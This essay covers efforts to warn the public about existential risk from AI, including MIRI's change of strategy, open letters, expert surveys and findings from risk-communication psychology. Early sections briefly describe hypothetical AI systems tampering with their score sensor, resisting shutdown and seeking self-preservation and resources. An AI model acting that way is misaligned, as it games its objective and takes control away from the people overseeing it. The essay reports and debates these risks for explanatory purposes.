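# Communicating Existential Risk from AI to the General Public

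## What does it mean to warn the public about existential risk from AI, and who has tried?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Some AI researchers and campaigners believe that advanced AI poses such a risk. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. For most of the subject's history, they spoke to one another, to AI researchers and to officials. Since 2023 they have increasingly turned to outreach, organised efforts to inform or persuade people outside the AI field. They have used open letters, a book, protests and online video.

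### The argument and the main reply

Their argument begins with the open aim of leading AI companies to build AI that is smarter than people. Engineers train such a system by adjusting a vast number of internal connections until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line. Even they cannot fully explain the result, and nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a system trained this way has the goals its makers intended. Its makers can switch off a weak system that has a wrong goal, but a system that outthinks them could foresee the attempt and prevent it, and people might then no longer decide what happens to them.

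In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky gave an example that needs little technical knowledge. The AI company DeepMind had built a program that learned Atari games by trying to maximise its score. If a far more capable system acting in the real world had the same kind of objective, its surest way to get a perfect score might be to tamper with the sensor that reports the score, then stop anyone from repairing the sensor or shutting the system down. Testing might never reveal the problem, because only a system that is capable enough and has enough access to the world could do this.

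People who accept this reasoning still disagree about the odds. Karnofsky's rough impression was that an accidental global catastrophe was not very likely overall, but that the stakes made it important anyway. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die (MIRI, 2025).

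The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the main sceptical answer in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it is a mistake to picture AI as a separate species. Other sceptics object to the warning itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. He was responding to a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had told a television audience that humanity might be gone in five years. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also distinguishes AI safety from AI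 doom.

Expert opinion depends a good deal on how the risk is worded. Most experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Yet Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of destroying humanity. A researcher can hold both views, since a 5% chance at some unstated date does not imply imminent danger.

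### A decade behind closed doors

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. By its own account, MIRI spent the next twenty years mostly doing research and talking to people who might join in (MIRI, 2024).

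Others also kept their distance from the public. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a new nonprofit, invited leading AI researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers to a meeting. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and forbade guests to share anyone's remarks without permission. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The money paid to train people who then found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

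Karnofsky, setting out plans for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest of these donors, explained why publicity worried him. He believed that efforts to raise the profile of the risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage. Such coverage could bring premature regulation, which might delay useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. It could also turn AI researchers, whose support he most wanted, against the whole subject. He also worried that paying people to study the misuse of AI would give them an incentive to seek as much attention as possible.

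By the end of 2022, insiders had many more reasons. Grace collected them while arguing that her colleagues should at least consider slowing AI down. Some told her that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors, let alone the public. Others expected that any slowdown would give the lead to China or to the least careful company, or that campaigning would betray friends who worked at AI companies. Participants in a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, added that the field was tiny and consisted largely of computer scientists with no gift for publicity. Many, they said, had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes discouraged colleagues who wanted to try it. Participants also discussed the theoretical argument that public opinion would have no time to matter if AI became superintelligent very suddenly, which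 one of them thought had been a factor but not the decisive one.

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, insiders also wanted to work quietly because they feared that attention would start a race between companies or governments to build superintelligence first. They could point to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, which warned of the danger but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But this is an odd argument for speaking only to elites, since members of the elite founded the company. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, had been guests at the closed meeting in Puerto Rico. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted by Transformer, compares the outcome to a world in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

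There was less evidence for the claim that ordinary people could not follow the argument. Grace had talked about AI risk with taxi drivers, a makeup artist and a therapist, and could not recall any trouble. This evidence is anecdotal, and strangers are often polite, but the people who made the claim had rarely tried explaining the argument to the public.

### The subject reaches the mass media

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 the following March. Within days of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 27,565 people had signed by 5 May. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short, and in a *TIME* article that March he demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on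 large training runs. His article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The chief executive of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, though the forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes that Meta was absent.

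The sentence contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy, which is surely part of why people who agreed on little else could sign it. Its purpose was also narrower than persuading the public. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), CAIS explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to open up discussion. Discussion did open up in 2023. At a US Senate forum later that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking those present for their probability of a doomsday scenario. However, the list of signatories also let later critics, such as the science writer Philip Ball (2026) in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describe extinction as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

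### Why MIRI changed course

In 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research, the sharpest turn any organisation made. It gave two main reasons. First, it had lost hope in a technical solution. Its president, Nate Soares, had conceded in 2020 that its latest research push had "largely failed", and GPT-4 then impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. Second, it had become more hopeful about the public. Non-specialists who met the argument in Yudkowsky's article and interviews reacted more reasonably than the staff had predicted, and Hinton, Bengio and the CAIS signatories had made the subject respectable. MIRI still thought its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan was even less likely to work.

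The evidence for a receptive public consisted of web traffic, conversations and the mood in Washington. Nobody had measured whether readers of the *TIME* article changed their minds. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was still the institute's real strength, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and company decision-makers were scarcer than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

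In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI (2024) aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Policymakers were the main audience. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents and because even an unpopular demand becomes easier to discuss once people have heard it. The staff had received plenty of advice to be more diplomatic but declined it. They argued that other groups already offered a softened version of the message, that audiences could tell when someone was managing them, and that a demand this large needed a full explanation. They planned to begin with durable material, including a short book, and left protests and demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour to others.

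The first person to reply to the strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80%. This reader objected that the case rests on informal argument and analogy, and yields almost no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Other commenters replied that people can sometimes foresee an outcome without knowing how it will come about, as early dreamers of flight did from watching birds. If the first reader is right, members of the public who hear the unsoftened message have little besides the speaker's reputation by which to judge it.

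### From the book to the streets

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. In December, MIRI wrote that media coverage was not the end goal and that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. MIRI was also still looking for someone to measure which kinds of argument work, two years after making communication a priority.

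By then other advocates had their own reasons to look beyond elites. Insider advocacy had produced results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes these gains as fragile. The Trump administration rescinded the order, the EU prepared to weaken and delay its law, and investors and AI executives put more than $100 million into political groups that oppose candidates who want stricter rules. A February 2025 forum post, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, argued that researchers and officials had made up their minds and that trying to persuade them further was nearly worthless.

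Some activists held street protests, and in 2025 a handful went on hunger strike in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. Nonprofits such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute began to pay video makers to cover existential risk from AI.

Plenty of people who fear superintelligence think this is a mistake. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom both Transformer articles discuss, believes that the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy mass movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a man who had reportedly written online about existential risk. An OpenAI executive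 blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", while the protest group PauseAI condemned the attack. One attack is not enough to establish how such warnings affect people in general, and Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings did not bring the violence one might have expected.

### What outreach is for

These campaigns have at least five different goals among them. Noah Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines AI outreach as informing and engaging the public both to grow the safety movement and to foster an informed and cautious society. *AI safety advocacy*, by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, uses "advocacy" for anything meant to influence political, economic or social institutions, from public education to lobbying.

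| Goal | What would count as success | An effort that pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People can explain why some experts fear losing control of AI | MIRI's book and its online supplement |
| Concern | People worry more, or rank the issue higher among their problems | Sponsored videos about AI catastrophe |
| Support for a policy | More people back a named measure | The 2023 pause letter |
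| Political action | People vote on the issue, write to representatives or protest | PauseAI's campaigns |
| Recruits | People join the field, give money or become communicators | The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for video makers |

A campaign can reach one of these goals and miss the next. MIRI wants legislators to understand the argument thoroughly, because it expects anyone who half understands it to settle for a useless compromise. It mainly needs voters to call loudly for regulation. The message may also have to change with the goal. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another forum post, credits ControlAI's three-person team with winning public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians by talking about extinction, but argues that opening with extinction is the wrong way to get citizens to organise and vote. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week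 on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, thinks that most people already agree and only need to be told that they have a voice. If he is right, campaigns that try to raise concern further are working on the wrong problem.

Success at one goal can damage another. Karnofsky feared that a more worried public would demand bad laws. Recruitment has the most awkward record. Grace notes that many people who came to AI out of concern for safety went on to advance the technology, and some now run the companies that build it.

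## How does this differ from ordinary science communication?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how scientists and officials describe dangers that their audience cannot see. This field is called risk communication, the study and practice of telling people about hazards, such as floods and vaccine side effects, so that they can judge them and act. People who warn of extinction from AI can use some of the field's methods, but they lack several things those methods depend on.

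### Vaccines, floods and extinction

The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes a fever seizure in roughly one in every 3,000 to 4,000 children. A doctor can tell parents this because health agencies have counted the cases. Hydrologists use decades of river readings to estimate the size of a "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. A homeowner can then calculate that the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰).

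Statisticians can put an upper limit on the rate of a harm that nobody has seen yet, as long as there have been enough trials. If none of 3,000 volunteers has a particular reaction to a vaccine, they divide three by the number of volunteers and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no trials from which to calculate such a limit. Humanity's long survival is also weak evidence, because the technology is new and because nobody would be around to record an extinction.

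Any estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is a judgement based on arguments, analogies and the behaviour of weaker systems. Experts on vaccines and floods also make judgements, but they have shared data that usually narrow their disagreements. AI researchers still disagree about whether the danger is real.

Ordinary risk communication also tends to inform a personal choice. A parent can accept or refuse a vaccine, and a household at risk of flooding can buy insurance, move its valuables upstairs or leave town. Someone who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone has no comparable way to protect themselves. They can vote, write to a representative or protest, but these work only if many others do the same.

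People who warn about AI usually want the public to support a policy as well as understand the risk. Climate scientists face the same temptation to combine the two, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff discussed in *Nonpersuasive Communication about Matters of Greatest Urgency* (2007). He argued for keeping informing people separate from persuading them. This is hard for an organisation such as MIRI, which explains the danger in order to win support for a worldwide halt. Having a policy in mind isn't dishonest, and most doctors who explain vaccines want people to take them. But a parent who distrusts the doctor can look up how many seizures followed vaccination, whereas a listener who distrusts MIRI has no comparable figure to check.

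Finally, flood engineers and vaccine makers get feedback. When a levee holds, the town can see the water on the other side, and when a vaccine works, doctors see fewer cases of the disease. But if governments banned superintelligence and no catastrophe followed, believers would credit the ban, sceptics would say there had never been any danger, and neither could prove the other wrong. If the warning were correct and governments ignored it, there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake, or the survivors might no longer be able to correct it. Smaller AI failures can provide some evidence in the meantime, but people who disagree about the large risk tend to disagree about what those failures mean.

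### What risk communicators learned

In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), Fischhoff described twenty years of risk communication as a series of stages, in each of which practitioners thought they had found the one thing they needed to do. At first they thought they only had to get the numbers right. When the public remained unconvinced, they told people the numbers, and then explained what the numbers meant. Next they pointed out that people already accepted similar risks, and then argued that the benefits justified the risk. Later they learned to treat people with respect, and then to make them partners in the decision. The last stage is to do all of these things, because treating people well doesn't make up for bad numbers.

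Communicating AI risk is difficult from the start because nobody can get the numbers right. Speakers can still give a figure and explain where it comes from, how widely experts differ, and whether it covers only extinction or lesser disasters too.

Comparing risks often fails to persuade people even when the numbers are accurate. In 1979 the physicist Richard Wilson calculated that living for five years at the boundary of a nuclear power plant carried about the same risk of death as eating forty tablespoons of peanut butter. Such comparisons can be correct and still annoy people, because they choose to eat peanut butter but the reactor's risk is imposed on them. The CAIS statement compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war for the opposite purpose, to show that the risk deserved more attention.

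The case for treating the public as partners is stronger than usual for AI risk. Experts have less authority where they lack data, and how much danger to accept in return for cures and wealth is a question of values, which computer scientists cannot settle for everyone else. But partnership is also harder to offer than it is with, for example, a proposed waste site, where residents can bargain over the design, the monitoring and their compensation. AI campaigners can consult the public about their message, but they cannot offer it a say in what gets built, because a handful of companies decide that.

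The habit of interviewing people about what they already believe before writing for them carries over from ordinary science communication with little change. When Fischhoff and his colleagues did this for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, they found that some people thought it contaminated a house permanently, like a chemical spill, and so saw little point in testing for it. Radon decays within days, so a homeowner who keeps more from entering has solved the problem. An expert who knew this might never have thought to mention it. AI specialists could easily make the same mistake by forgetting that most people imagine programmers writing the system's goals line by line.

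### The deficit model

Scientists who met public opposition long assumed that people lacked the facts and would come round once they had them, an assumption critics named the deficit model. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case where this assumption failed, among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident landed on their hills. Government scientists announced that restrictions on selling sheep would last three weeks. They had relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the peaty soil of the hills it kept passing into the grass, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The farmers knew their land and could see that the scientists didn't. The scientists lost trust because of their own certainty more than any ignorance among the farmers.

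Broader evidence also counts against the model, though it does not show that facts are useless. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were slightly more favourable towards it. On disputed subjects, knowledge can even increase disagreement. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that Americans with the best scientific and numerical skills were the most divided about climate change, because they were better at defending the view their own group already held.

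People on both sides of the AI argument still reason this way. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". But in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared researchers with the British public and found that both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The groups differed much more about benefits. About 36% of the public thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public figures date from a year earlier, but it gives little support to the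 idea that the public fears AI because it misunderstands the dangers.

People who worry about extinction also apply a deficit model to experts, attributing their lack of concern to a lack of knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found that the least concerned knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Field concludes that communicators should begin by teaching such concepts. That could be right, but causation might easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme.

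The deficit model is partly right here. People cannot weigh an argument they have never heard, and facts may count for more while a subject is new and few people have taken sides. But someone who hears the argument and rejects it has not necessarily failed to understand it.

### Why there is no "97%" for AI

Many people greatly underestimate how far climate scientists agree, so campaigners began telling them that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming. This message seemed unusually effective. According to the gateway belief model, it raises people's estimate of expert agreement, which makes them more likely to think that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and these beliefs increase their support for action.

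Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) tested the model on about 1,100 Americans, and the message raised estimates of expert agreement by roughly 13 percentage points. A replication with more than 6,000 people in 2019 produced a similar rise. The evidence for the model's later steps is weaker. Kahan reanalysed the first experiment and argued that people who saw the message hardly differed from the control group in their support for action. In a 2024 experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues found that the message corrected estimates of agreement and slightly raised belief and worry, but did not raise support for public action.

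Even this modest tool requires a consensus, and there isn't one on extinction from AI. It also requires an audience that underestimates the experts' view, which a communicator about AI cannot assume. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people attending a book talk at Harvard how likely extinction from AI was. Before the talk, the median answer fell between 40 and 60%, while the median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The audience had chosen to hear Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers do not represent the public's views. But telling this audience what researchers think would presumably have reassured them.

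Communicators can still find agreement on weaker claims. Some 70% of researchers told Grace and colleagues that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and about 78% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Communicators can fairly cite either figure to someone who thinks that no serious scientist cares, but not as evidence that extinction is likely. Of Field's respondents, 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so some must have agreed with both of Field's statements.

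Communicators can be tempted to turn a survey with divided results into a slogan. In a widely seen 2023 presentation, *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Center for Humane Technology told its audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure came from one survey question, which 162 people answered. Another group of researchers in the same survey answered a slightly different question, and their median estimate was 5%.

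### What AI researchers say when asked for a number

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run this series of surveys since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

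| What would cause the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the largest group, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). A campaigner who cites the mean of 16% and a sceptic who cites the median of 5% are both correct.

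The second row should be a warning to both. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the broader outcome in the first row. Yet researchers gave it a higher probability, as they did in 2022, and the groups were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The same researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but their estimate for all occupations becoming automatable did not reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that such large effects of wording are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the answers.

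Other critics object to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the survey and declined to take part because he thought many of its questions took the point of view of "doomers", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are.

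In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the organisers paid participants, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It also looked separately at researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried activists filled the sample. It gives less reason to trust the number itself, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, and 5% may be what a person says to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

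AI Impacts makes a more modest claim for the survey, which seems right. Thousands of rough guesses are enough to show that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously, contrary to what people used to say.

### Newer surveys ask different questions

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but late in 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. When Kauk needed human answers for comparison in November 2026, he used those from 2023. The best-known expert numbers are therefore three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since. The numbers may have changed less than one would expect, though. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at everything moved thirteen years earlier, but the median estimates of extinction risk did not change.

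In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing about AI most worried them, deliberately avoiding probabilities. In the results, published in 2026, only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, which many campaigners would count as the same concern. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. The figure doesn't contradict the earlier medians, because someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud this year. The survey also had a low response rate. The reported 7.6% counts everyone who started it, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were about 4% of those invited, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey.

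A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Their definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. A communicator who quotes this result beside an extinction estimate is comparing different kinds of outcome, and few listeners would notice.

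Researchers may also have become more willing to slow AI development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% said faster progress would. In a new survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This suggests a real shift, but comparing the two figures doesn't show its size, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and did not offer stopping as an answer.

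### Is this a "low-probability" risk?

Many people in the AI debate would not call extinction a low-probability event, although writers on risk often class it with asteroid strikes as "low-probability, high-consequence". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of what insiders call P(doom), a person's probability that AI will end in catastrophe. The estimates range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20%, and Yudkowsky's is above 95%. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

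Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano used that figure for the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by any route. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die within those ten years at 20%. He added that he would probably give different numbers on another day. The disagreement remains large even when people answer the same question. Kauk notes that specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, differ roughly tenfold.

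Whether a risk counts as low also depends on the standard. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally tries to keep one person's lifetime risk of cancer from a polluted site between one in a million and one in ten thousand. A 5% chance is 500 times the upper limit of that range, and it concerns everyone at once. Even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% equals that upper limit. A speaker who calls the risk small may mean only that it is below 50%, while a listener takes it to be negligible.

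Many people will now ask a chatbot the question instead of an expert. Kauk asked 241 language models the first of the 2023 survey questions, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing their training data, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who compares answers from four chatbots could easily conclude that the experts agree.

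## How do people understand a small or disputed chance of human extinction?

Someone who hears that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity has to judge how concerned to be. Psychologists have mostly studied how people make such judgments about accidents, illnesses and small sums of money. Few have asked about extinction, so our understanding depends heavily on how well those findings apply to it.

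### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Fischhoff, his fellow psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants estimated how risky each one was and rated it on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and how well science understands it. The scales formed two groups, and ratings within each group tended to rise and fall together. The researchers called one group dread, which covers risks that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level, and the other unfamiliarity, which covers risks that are new, delayed and poorly understood. Slovic summarised this work, now known as the psychometric approach, in *Perception of risk* (1987), hoping to help officials anticipate how the public would respond to hazards.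 The work offered an explanation for why the Oregon participants ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of the 30 items while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 83 Americans online. The order of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years, and dread mattered more than before. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people.

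Extinction from AI would presumably score near the top of almost every scale, because it would be new and fatal, nobody could avoid it through skill or care, and scientists disagree about it. People should therefore find it alarming when asked about it. But participants in these studies rate whatever is on the researcher's list, so the studies don't measure how often people think about a danger. People also tend to think that useful technologies are safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern in fields from gene technology to nuclear energy, then applies the psychometric approach to AI. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day may judge AI to be safer for that reason alone.

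### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and largely ignore how likely it is. He called this probability neglect. For example, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students in 2001 how much they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing $20, the typical student would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical student would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from drinking water. A tenfold difference in the risk affected their answers less when he described the cancer in gruesome detail.

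A frightened listener might therefore react in much the same way to a 0.1% chance of extinction as to a 10% chance, and arguing that the chance is smaller would do little to reassure them. But probability neglect depends on feeling, and most people can imagine an electric shock much more easily than the end of humanity. Someone who hears the warning as science fiction may feel too little emotion about the outcome.

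### How much a 5% chance weighs

Even without strong emotion, people do not treat probabilities in proportion to their size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured this by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain amounts of money. The typical student found a 5% chance of losing $100 about as bad as a certain loss of $8, though the average loss from such a gamble is only $5. From many such choices they estimated a decision weight, which is the influence a probability has on a choice. For losses, the weight of a probability p is

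w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.69.

For a 5% chance, p^g is 0.05^0.69, or about 0.127, and (1 − p)^g is 0.95^0.69, or about 0.965. Their sum, 1.092, raised to the power 1/0.69 is about 1.136, and dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives about 0.11. People therefore give a stated 5% chance about as much weight as they would give 11% if they weighted probabilities proportionally.

| Stated chance of a loss | Weight in the decision |
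|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% |

The function exaggerates small chances and shrinks the ratios between them. A 5% chance is 50 times as large as a 0.1% chance but gets only about 13 times as much weight. If the function applied to extinction, a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% and a worried researcher's estimate of 5% would sound closer together than they are.

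There are good reasons to doubt that it applies so neatly. Tversky and Kahneman considered the formula a good approximation only between 5% and 95%, so the figure for 0.1% is an extrapolation. They also expected people to be cautious about unlikely losses only when the outcomes were not extreme, and the students in their study chose between hypothetical sums of up to $400. The weights also describe how people choose rather than what they believe, so someone who is told 5% can believe it and still act as if the chance were higher.

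People may also be split in a way the average doesn't show. In McClelland, Schulze and Coursey's *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), people bid real money for insurance against a loss. When the chance of loss was 1%, some bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth, while at higher probabilities the average bid was about what it was worth. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), which also reported insurance experiments, suggested that people refuse to protect themselves when a probability falls below some threshold. An audience that hears "one in a thousand" could likewise divide into people who dismiss the danger and people who can't stop thinking about it, with few in between.

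### A risk that nobody has experienced

The people in these experiments read the odds, but people often have to learn the odds by living with a risk. They then tend to make the opposite mistake, giving rare outcomes too little weight. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 100 students in Haifa. Half of them read descriptions of gambles. The others could press each of two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for money. In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

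This happens partly because people take small samples. Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, and someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time. Other researchers thought small samples could explain the whole effect, but Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events more than sampling error alone would explain.

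Nobody can learn the chance of extinction by sampling outcomes, so someone who hears a figure for the first time is like the students who read the odds, and may give the danger more weight than its probability warrants. But listeners then use AI for another year without disaster, and they may remember other predictions of doom that came to nothing. In experiments, people who read the odds and then choose repeatedly, seeing the result each time, at first avoid an option with a 1-in-20 chance of a large loss but soon come to prefer it. Warnings about AI could lose their force in the same way, although a game with immediate results is only a loose analogy. Years without disaster would be poor evidence of safety, because even a 5% risk spread evenly over a century would leave a 97% chance of surviving the first fifty years.

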